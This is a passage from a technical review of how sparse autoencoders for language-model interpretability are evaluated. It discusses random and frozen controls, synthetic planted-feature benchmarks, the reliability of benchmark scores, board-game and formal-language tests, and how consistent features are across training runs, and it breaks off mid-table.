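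A likely reason is that a random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Monday", which is easy to describe and test. The control lacks this consistency. Heap and colleagues suggest two ways a random network could produce activations that suit an SAE. The input may already be a sparse sum of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W then gives another sparse sum, (WD)z, with the same code. Alternatively, the random layers may make the activations sparser. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both ideas but did not settle which matters more in transformers.

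The trained models did differ in how many different words a latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t, measured over the texts that activate the latent most strongly. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents still responded mainly to one or a few words.

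Heap and colleagues therefore propose measuring how abstract latents are, as well as how well descriptions fit them. They acknowledge that entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. Entropy was also high in the control, whose latents were nearly impossible to describe, so a high value is informative only alongside a good description score. A low value can also be misleading, since a latent that responds to "bank" only when the text is about rivers would have an entropy of 0 even though the model needs the context to compute it.

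The experiment shows that a high average description score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the language model learned. SAEs for trained models may still find more than single words, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim otherwise.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question. They kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. If the usual scores reward an SAE for learning the right features, an SAE that is unable to learn them should do much worse. They built three controls:

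- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the thresholds for activity and the decoder are trained.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

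Korznikov and colleagues based the third control on an observation from training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This led them to suspect that SAEs succeed mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

The SAEs and controls were trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and wrote a description of the latent. A second copy then used the description to judge 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. An SAE's description score is the average over 200 latents.

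The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B at an L0 of 160. All results except the description scores are averages over three training runs. Probing predicts a concept from one or five latents, and RAVEL edits single facts about cities.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
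| Explained variance, BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Description score, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Probing, one latent, JumpReLU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, one latent, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents, JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Probing, five latents, BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
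| RAVEL, JumpReLU | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| RAVEL, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single control matched the fully trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these figures come from different controls. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but did worse at probing.

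They also tested the differences for significance in all three layers, with two ways of drawing the random numbers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for the most striking results, but it is not a random SAE. Suppose that a latent starts in the direction w and the useful direction u is at right angles to it. Training can move the latent to

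d = 0.8w + 0.6u

which has length 1, keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with w and has a similarity of 0.6 with u, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Four soft-frozen latents with unrelated starting directions could do even better together. If each moves towards u in this way and all four are equally active, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with u.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach an arbitrary direction exactly is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument that soft-frozen latents can't equal the model's features, but it doesn't rule out that they learn to overlap with them.

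An experiment with stricter limits suggests this overlap matters. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs for the same layer, whose starting directions were all drawn evenly from the whole space. The second column gives the largest cosine similarity a latent can reach with a direction at right angles to its starting direction.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Possible similarity to u | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
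|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.95 closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained SAE, and about three quarters of the gap on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues note that probing and RAVEL scores change little between 0.95 and 0.80, and conclude that these scores are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. The first row suggests instead that a little learning is enough to get most of the RAVEL score. Their conclusion holds up better for probing, where the strictly frozen decoder did as well as any of the soft-frozen ones.

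The frozen-decoder control isn't completely random either, because its encoder is trained. Description scores and probing depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, which the encoder determines. Good scores with a frozen decoder therefore show that an encoder can learn to activate latents in recognisable patterns even when their decoder directions are arbitrary. This is a reason not to treat a latent's decoder direction as a feature of the model just because the latent has a good description.

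The frozen encoder is the better control for description scores because it makes the pattern of activity itself random. It did much worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Paulo and colleagues got a similar result for Gemma 2-9B with an SAE whose encoder and decoder were both random. Its median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Description scores can therefore distinguish learned patterns of activity from random ones, at least in a trained language model. With harder inactive texts, they might also have distinguished the soft-frozen decoder from the trained SAE.

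On RAVEL, the strictly frozen controls scored well below the trained SAEs at layer 12. The gap is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At the other two layers, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and most controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One control at the Llama layer failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, and still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. The gaps at these layers are therefore small because the trained SAEs hardly worked for editing, not because random parts are good enough for it.

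Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and the results support this more modest conclusion. A description score of 0.88 or a probing accuracy of 0.69 is not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's features, because an SAE that can't represent them accurately gets the same score.

### Choosing a control

A control should remove the one thing that the claim is about and keep everything else the same.

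| Claim | What to make random | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The latents reflect something the language model learned | The language model's weights | The text and the SAE's training |
| The SAE has learned when its latents should be active | The encoder | The training of thresholds and decoder |
| The decoder directions matter for reconstruction or editing | The decoder directions, strictly frozen | The training of the encoder |
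| The description fits this latent in particular | The assignment of descriptions to latents | The test texts and the scorer |

For example, a researcher who claims that an SAE has found how a model represents irony needs more than a frozen-encoder control. The SAE might easily beat that control but do no better than an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, which would mean that the supposed irony latent responds to a few words typical of ironic text.

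Controls can also rule out simpler explanations for a good result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a description score of 0.87 for the neurons of a language model designed to have few active neurons. The neurons of an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.67, so the extra width alone doesn't explain the result.

For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a minimal protocol:

1. Train all three frozen controls on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. For the frozen decoder, draw the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. For the other two, draw them evenly from all directions.
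2. Evaluate the SAE and the controls on every metric that is supposed to show meaningful features.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds where possible.
4. Read the gap separately for each metric and don't reduce the results to a single pass or fail.

The covariance in the first step makes the frozen decoder a stronger control. It raised the explained variance of the BatchTopK control from 0.43 to 0.57, because the random directions are then more likely to be ones along which activations vary most. Researchers should also check that each control has trained properly, since outperforming a collapsed control, like the one for Llama, is not evidence that the features are valid.

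### Reporting the gap

A raw difference between two scores is hard to interpret because metrics have different chance levels. One remedy is to report how much of the trained SAE's advantage over chance the control retains:

share retained = (control − chance) / (trained − chance)

For the BatchTopK SAE in the first table, the frozen decoder retains 87% of the score for probing with one latent but only 25% of the RAVEL score, taking 0.5 as chance for RAVEL. Probing is therefore weak evidence for the decoder directions, and RAVEL is considerably stronger.

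The gap also needs a margin of error. In the probing comparison, the trained SAE scored 0.721 with a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs, and the frozen decoder scored 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.014. With three runs each, the difference of 0.029 has a standard error of about 0.017. These results are compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large, so they don't establish that the two SAEs are equally good.

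It helps to decide in advance what gap between the SAE and the control would count. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE codes to match items such as formal mathematics and terms from different languages, and compared them with a random dictionary that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The paper set a rule beforehand that its main claim would stand if the SAE was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. With one comparison added later, the SAE was better in 16 of 17. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's ordinary activations. These results are good evidence that what the SAE learned is useful for matching, and that sparsity alone does not explain its advantage.

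Explained variance can hide poor reconstruction by both an SAE and its control. In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen 2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A control that reconstructed only this direction would also score almost 100%, so researchers should also report explained variance with the direction removed.

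Similarly, the average description score over random latents may not hold for the latents that matter most. In GPT-2, the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage had an average AUC of 0.47, compared with 0.75 for random latents. When the explainer and the scorer swapped roles, the figures were 0.67 and 0.71, so the gap depends heavily on the language models that do the scoring.

Korznikov and colleagues did not run their controls on crosscoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same. If a frozen decoder gave every latent a decoder vector of length 1 for both the base model and the chat model, every latent would count as shared, and the control could not test a claim about chat-only latents. A better control for such a claim would freeze the vectors' directions at random and let training adjust their lengths.

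## Synthetic data and the reliability of the scores

Random controls show how much of a score an SAE can get without learning, but not whether the directions it does learn are the right ones. Researchers can check that directly only when they have planted the features themselves. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a set of vectors of length 1 as the feature directions.
2. For each artificial activation, draw at random which features are active and how strongly.
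3. Add up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength.
4. Train an SAE on the sums, without showing it the directions.
5. Compare the SAE's decoder directions, and the samples on which its latents are active, with the planted features.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test of this kind in 2022. They planted twice as many features in artificial data as the data had dimensions. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all of them, over an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but found the wrong directions. Their results for a small language model looked so different from those for the artificial data that they couldn't tell whether the SAE had found the model's features.

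### Counting recovered features

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible, and averages the result:

MCC = (1/M) Σ |w · f|

The sum runs over the M matched pairs, where w is a latent's decoder direction and f is the direction of the feature matched to it. M is the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features.

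Suppose the planted features are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and an SAE has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). The similarities are:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Latent 2 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives a total of 1.08. The opposite pairing gives 1.56, so the MCC is 1.56 / 2 = 0.78. Matching each latent to its nearest feature would pair both with A and give an average of 0.88, although neither latent is close to B.

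Firing F1 compares activity instead of directions. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to its decoder direction, calculates the F1 score, and averages over latents. In the example, both latents count as detectors for A. If A is active on 100 samples and latent 2 is active on 100, 90 of them with A, latent 2 has an F1 of 0.9. Latent 1 is active on 150 samples, 75 of them with A, so it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.6. The firing F1 is therefore 0.75, and B has no effect on it. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* also reports uniqueness, the number of different features that the latents track divided by the number of latents, which is 0.5 here.

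An SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a latent that points exactly along its feature but activates too often has a perfect cosine similarity and a low F1. Random latents also score above zero on MCC, because with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest feature.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

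Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and compared each planted feature with its nearest latent.

In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. The size of the gap is still surprising, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample, which should suit BatchTopK better.

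In the other version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in real SAEs. The most frequent features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on roughly one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. These percentages count rare and common features equally, but the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity in this data. An SAE that learned only those would therefore have learned more than half of the activity in a typical sample, which would not be true if all features were equally frequent.

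In these unusually crowded data, the 20 active features in a sample cause an encoder to register a false reading along each inactive feature. The false reading has a typical size of √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, compared with about 1 for a truly active feature. Because nearly 3,200 features are inactive, dozens of them will look as strong as the active ones. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be recovered. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can reconstruct the data well at the correct L0 without recovering most of the features, but 7–9% is not an estimate of how much SAEs recover from language models.

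### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to be larger and closer to what researchers expect inside a language model. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions. Their planned frequencies fall from 40% of samples to 0.05%, following a power law. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, with four children under each parent and three levels below the root. To generate an activation, the software takes these steps:

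1. It draws one random number per feature from a normal distribution with weak correlations between features.
2. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which the software sets to give the intended frequency.
3. A child becomes inactive if its parent is inactive, and if several siblings are active, only one of them, chosen at random, stays on.
4. Each active feature gets a strength, which for children also rises and falls with the parent's.
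5. The software adds up the directions.

About 34 features are active per sample. False readings from inactive features have a typical size of √(34/768) ≈ 0.21, less than half their size in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAEs for language models are also too narrow. About 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active per sample, and the table gives results for SAEs with an L0 of 25.

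| SAE | Firing F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction and the worst firing F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this overlap lowered the explained variance of every other design. It raised the Matching Pursuit SAE's explained variance but lowered its MCC and F1. At each step, this SAE's encoder selects the latent that best fits the remaining error, and when directions overlap heavily, a latent for an absent feature will often fit. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve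 reconstruction by using the wrong latents.

The Matryoshka SAE's lead should be read with some caution because its prior suits this data. Parents in the trees are more frequent than their children, and the nested loss favours frequent, general latents. On Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had no trees, the Matryoshka SAE failed along with most of the others. Its lead also depends on the L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents in the Matryoshka SAE. When they made feature strengths vary much more, the standard L1 SAE had the highest MCC, so a ranking from one kind of synthetic data may not hold for other data.

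### The smallest reliable difference

On synthetic data, retraining changes the F1, MCC and explained variance in the table by less than 0.005, so the large gaps between designs are easy to see. Scores for real language models are noisier. Chanin's May 2026 audit of the SAEBench scores, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same public SAE, which has about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B. Since the SAE didn't change, any variation came from the test itself, such as the choice of examples or the training of the probes.

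If s is the standard deviation of these five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For 95% confidence, one would normally multiply this by 1.96. But s is itself uncertain because it comes from only five runs, so the right multiplier is 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

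Suppose two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.69 for probing with one latent. In the original version of the test, which uses five datasets, s is 0.009 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.035, so the gap of 0.03 could be noise. In the version with 113 datasets, s is 0.001 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.004, so the same gap would be reliable.

Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives 2.3s for averages of three runs and 1.5s for averages of five. The audit prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low. But the threshold accounts only for noise in the test. Retraining an SAE from another random start also changes its score, so a difference above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ, not that one design is better.

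The table includes two further checks from the audit. One follows four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. The other uses 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five designs and seven L0 values, and calculates the rank correlation between each score and the known MCC.

| Score | Mean ± s | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Correlation with known MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
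| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.004 | rises | – |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.035 | rises | 0.70 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 ± 0.001 | 0.004 | rises | – |
| Description score | 0.839 ± 0.004 | 0.016 | rises | – |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 ± 0.008 | 0.031 | falls for both BatchTopK SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 ± 0.022 | 0.086 | falls | −0.64 |
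| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 ± 0.010 | about 0.04 | rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 ± 0.010 | 0.039 | falls | 0.60 |

The probing correlation comes from artificial tasks of detecting whether a single planted feature is active. RAVEL and description scores need real text, so no such correlation is available for them.

A low s doesn't make a score valid. Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE among its latents. The probing and description scores stayed the same because they depend only on the encoder, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

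### Why SCR and TPP failed

SCR and TPP switch off the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on probes. The researcher chooses how many latents to switch off, and neither test works well across the usual range of that number. With ten latents, the TPP score improves during training, as it should, but the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is larger than the score. With 500, the score is less noisy but gets worse as the SAE trains, which would imply that a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one.

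SCR has a similar problem with large numbers of latents, where it gives higher scores to SAEs with a lower MCC. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most frequent planted features, with exactly the right strengths. Even when SCR used only ten latents, it ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The fixed number of latents switched off may explain much of this. If a single latent carries the unwanted concept, switching off ten also removes nine others that may be useful. If the SAE spreads the concept over ten latents, all ten that are removed carry it. As training concentrates concepts in fewer latents, more of the 500 would be unrelated to the unwanted concept, and both scores would fall. The audit establishes the decline but doesn't test this explanation.

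The evidence against SCR and TPP is stronger on some points than others. With ten latents, SCR correlated with MCC about as well as probing did. Chanin stresses that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the synthetic data, but each figure is imprecise because it comes from only five trained SAEs. TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with MCC on the standard data, but its correlation was 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants. Those figures include a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which make a high correlation easier to get. The decline during training is the better reason to avoid both tests with large numbers of latents, because it doesn't depend on synthetic data.

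### Why the larger probing test did best

The 113-dataset version of probing averages over many more datasets than the original, which cancels much of the noise. SCR and TPP, by comparison, use two datasets each. The larger probing test also tunes each probe's regularisation (its penalty on large weights) by cross-validation instead of using one fixed setting. When the four SAEs differed greatly in design and sparsity, the gaps between their scores on this test were 5 to 7 times the fluctuation between training snapshots, compared with about 4 times for the original version with one latent.

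Probing scores also correlated fairly well with known quality. On the synthetic data, Chanin used 92 tasks, some of which tested for combinations such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or feature 1,037". With 16 latents, the correlation with MCC was 0.87 for combinations but only 0.49 for single features. The single-feature tasks had become too easy, and nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on them even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As a negative control, Chanin tested features too rare for the SAEs to track, and the correlations were weak.

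Close variants are harder for the scores to tell apart. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starts, that differed only in how many prefixes the loss used at each training step, from one to four. When the larger probing test used one latent, 27% of the variation in its score came from the choice of variant, 8% from the random start and 65% from fluctuations between snapshots. Simulations with pure noise almost never gave the variants a share above 20%, so the test detected some difference between them. The variants' share exceeded 20% for only 7 of the 34 scores, and four of those measured basics such as reconstruction and the share of live latents. When the larger probing test used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three random starts.

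A researcher who trains each variant once and reports the best will therefore often pick a winner by chance. But nobody knows how much these four variants differ in quality, and they may be almost equally good, so a test that can't separate them isn't necessarily flawed. Chanin compares the scores with reconstruction error, which ranked the variants identically each time, but reconstruction error is itself an unreliable guide to recovery. The different scores agreed moderately on how to rank the four very different SAEs (average correlation 0.44) and hardly at all on the close variants (0.08).

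### From artificial data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Its artificial activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE's failure there can't be explained by a language model representing things differently. The poor firing F1 of Matching Pursuit SAEs therefore counts seriously against them, and the imperfect scores of all five designs show that the training method is at least part of the problem.

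An SAE's failure on synthetic data counts fully against it only if the data is realistic, since a designer could make any SAE fail by packing in enough features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to make their synthetic features overlap as much as those in a real model. They estimate that the overlap is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2-2B. The exact number of features matters little, because overlap grows only with the square root of the number's logarithm. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set the strength of correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

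Success on synthetic data transfers less well to language models, which may have features that are not single directions, or dependencies that nobody thought to include in the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results do carry over, since the synthetic data reproduce patterns known from language models, such as the Matryoshka SAE's good probing scores despite poor reconstruction. This gives their argument some support, but many other kinds of artificial data might reproduce the same patterns. The argument is also partly circular, because it relies on agreement with SAEBench to show that the synthetic data are realistic, and Chanin's audit then uses the synthetic data to judge SAEBench.

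### Board games

Researchers can also train a real network on a task whose rules they know. This is closer to studying a language model than using synthetic data is, and they still know some of what the network should represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two eight-layer networks that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The training data listed only moves, not board positions. A network has to track the position to predict legal moves, and earlier studies had found that linear probes could read the position from the activations.

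The researchers made a list of properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". In chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 of them. They then scored the SAEs in two ways:

- **Coverage.** For each property, find the latent and threshold with the highest F1, and average these F1 scores over all properties.
- **Board reconstruction.** Use 1,000 games to find, for each property, all latents with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, predict the property whenever any of these latents is active, and calculate the F1 of the predicted board.

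The table gives the best result for each method at layer 6.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs contained most of the information about the board, but usually not as one latent per piece and square. For example, one latent might be active when a knight is on f3 and the king has castled, and another when a knight is on f3 and the king has not castled. Each is precise but misses many cases, so coverage is low, even though the two together reconstruct the square perfectly. The probes show that the network has the information, but not that it uses single squares as units. A coverage of 0.48 could therefore reflect either poor latents or a poor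 list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the list depends on what researchers think to include.

Unlike many description scores, both board scores clearly separate trained networks from random ones, because a random network doesn't do the computation needed to work out where every piece stands.

Part of the board can still be guessed without this computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that board reconstruction for chess reaches 0.52 even at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, if the score includes pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay on those squares, so a guess based only on the move number can place many of them correctly. A fair score would leave those squares out or subtract the score of such a guess.

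SAEs with 8,192 latents had better board scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and how well the network predicted moves from the reconstruction.

### Formal languages

In a formal language, explicit rules determine which strings are valid. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three formal languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a fragment of English with simple subject–verb–object sentences. More than 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid. To produce valid arithmetic expressions, a transformer has to keep count of how many more expressions the string needs, so the researchers knew at least one quantity it should represent.

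Some latents in the TopK SAEs fitted these expectations. One was active exactly when the arithmetic string needed one more expression. Others responded to deeply nested brackets or to a part of speech, such as adjectives. All of these latents would do very well in a test against known categories.

Yet changing these latents had no visible effect on the output. When Menon and colleagues set the counting latent to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum, strings that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions still got the right number. Changing the adjective latent affected neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences. Since the transformer must count somehow, the count probably reaches the output by another route, perhaps through other latents that carry the same information. The experiment changed only one latent at a time, so it can't rule that out.

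The results also depended heavily on training details that researchers may regard as minor. When a TopK SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations for arithmetic, 99.9% of the transformer's strings were valid if the SAE used no normalisation, but none were valid if it normalised both its inputs and its reconstructions. For brackets, no combination of settings averaged much above 50%. The choice of architecture also matters. Hindupur and colleagues used the same English grammar and found latents that were active together across different parts of speech in every SAE except their own SpaDE.

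Menon and colleagues then added a term to the loss to encourage latents that affect the transformer's output. It mixes the codes of two tokens from the same string and penalises the SAE if the resulting output differs from the same mixture of the two original outputs. With this term, strengthening the adjective latent made nouns more likely to follow, as the grammar requires, but the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the effect became large. The term is another structured prior with its own bias, because it favours latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. It produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible successors are always the same in this grammar, but none for nouns, whose successors depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object. It also found nothing for the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the transformer has to count.

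## Repeating the training to see which features return

Researchers can compare an SAE trained on artificial data with the features they planted. For a real language model, the closest substitute is to train a second SAE from different random starting weights and compare the two. A latent that reflects something in the model's activations should appear in both, while one that exists only because of the first run's starting weights will probably be missing from the second.

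### Matching latents between runs

The test has four steps:

1. Train a second SAE and change one thing: the random seed, the training data or the number of latents.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every latent in the first SAE and every latent in the second.
3. Pair the latents one to one, as for the MCC, usually with a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Report the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, and break it down by how often the latents are active.

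The MCC between the two SAEs is then the average similarity of the pairs. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, scores two random dictionaries the same way to find the chance level. A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but papers apply it differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose and a strict count. The loose count includes a latent if any decoder direction in the other SAE is similar enough. The strict count also compares encoder vectors, and both comparisons must match the latent to the same partner.

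Comparing latents by decoder direction can give a different result from comparing them by firing, because firing depends on the encoder. Suppose two runs each have a "dog" latent with the direction (1, 0), but the second run also has a "labrador" latent that fires on labradors in place of the "dog" latent. If half of the dogs are labradors, the two "dog" latents have a decoder similarity of 1, but the second fires on half as many tokens. Conversely, latents in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAEs had recognisable firing patterns but arbitrary directions, so two such SAEs could match in firing but not in direction. In ordinary SAEs, the two measures usually agree for close pairs. Leask and colleagues found that, among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, this similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

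### How many latents return with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different starting weights. Under the strict count with a threshold of 0.7, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% in SAEs with 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in total. About 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

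Agreement between runs was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents per token, and it increased with longer training. The most frequently active latents tended to return in every run, while the rarest tended not to return in any, though many unmatched latents were fairly active. Some unmatched latents were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss recognisable patterns that appear in another.

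Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and try to improve it. Without agreement, they say, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and descriptions written for one SAE are useless for the next. They accept single runs for exploration but not for claims about causes or safety. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens, reached an average decoder similarity of 0.80 between runs. Average similarity rose with how often latents were active, from 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2 in a million tokens to 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 in a million.

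Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement over three runs, so 0.80 is achievable rather than typical. It is also the average similarity across pairs, not the share of pairs that match. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

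| Comparison | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 30% |
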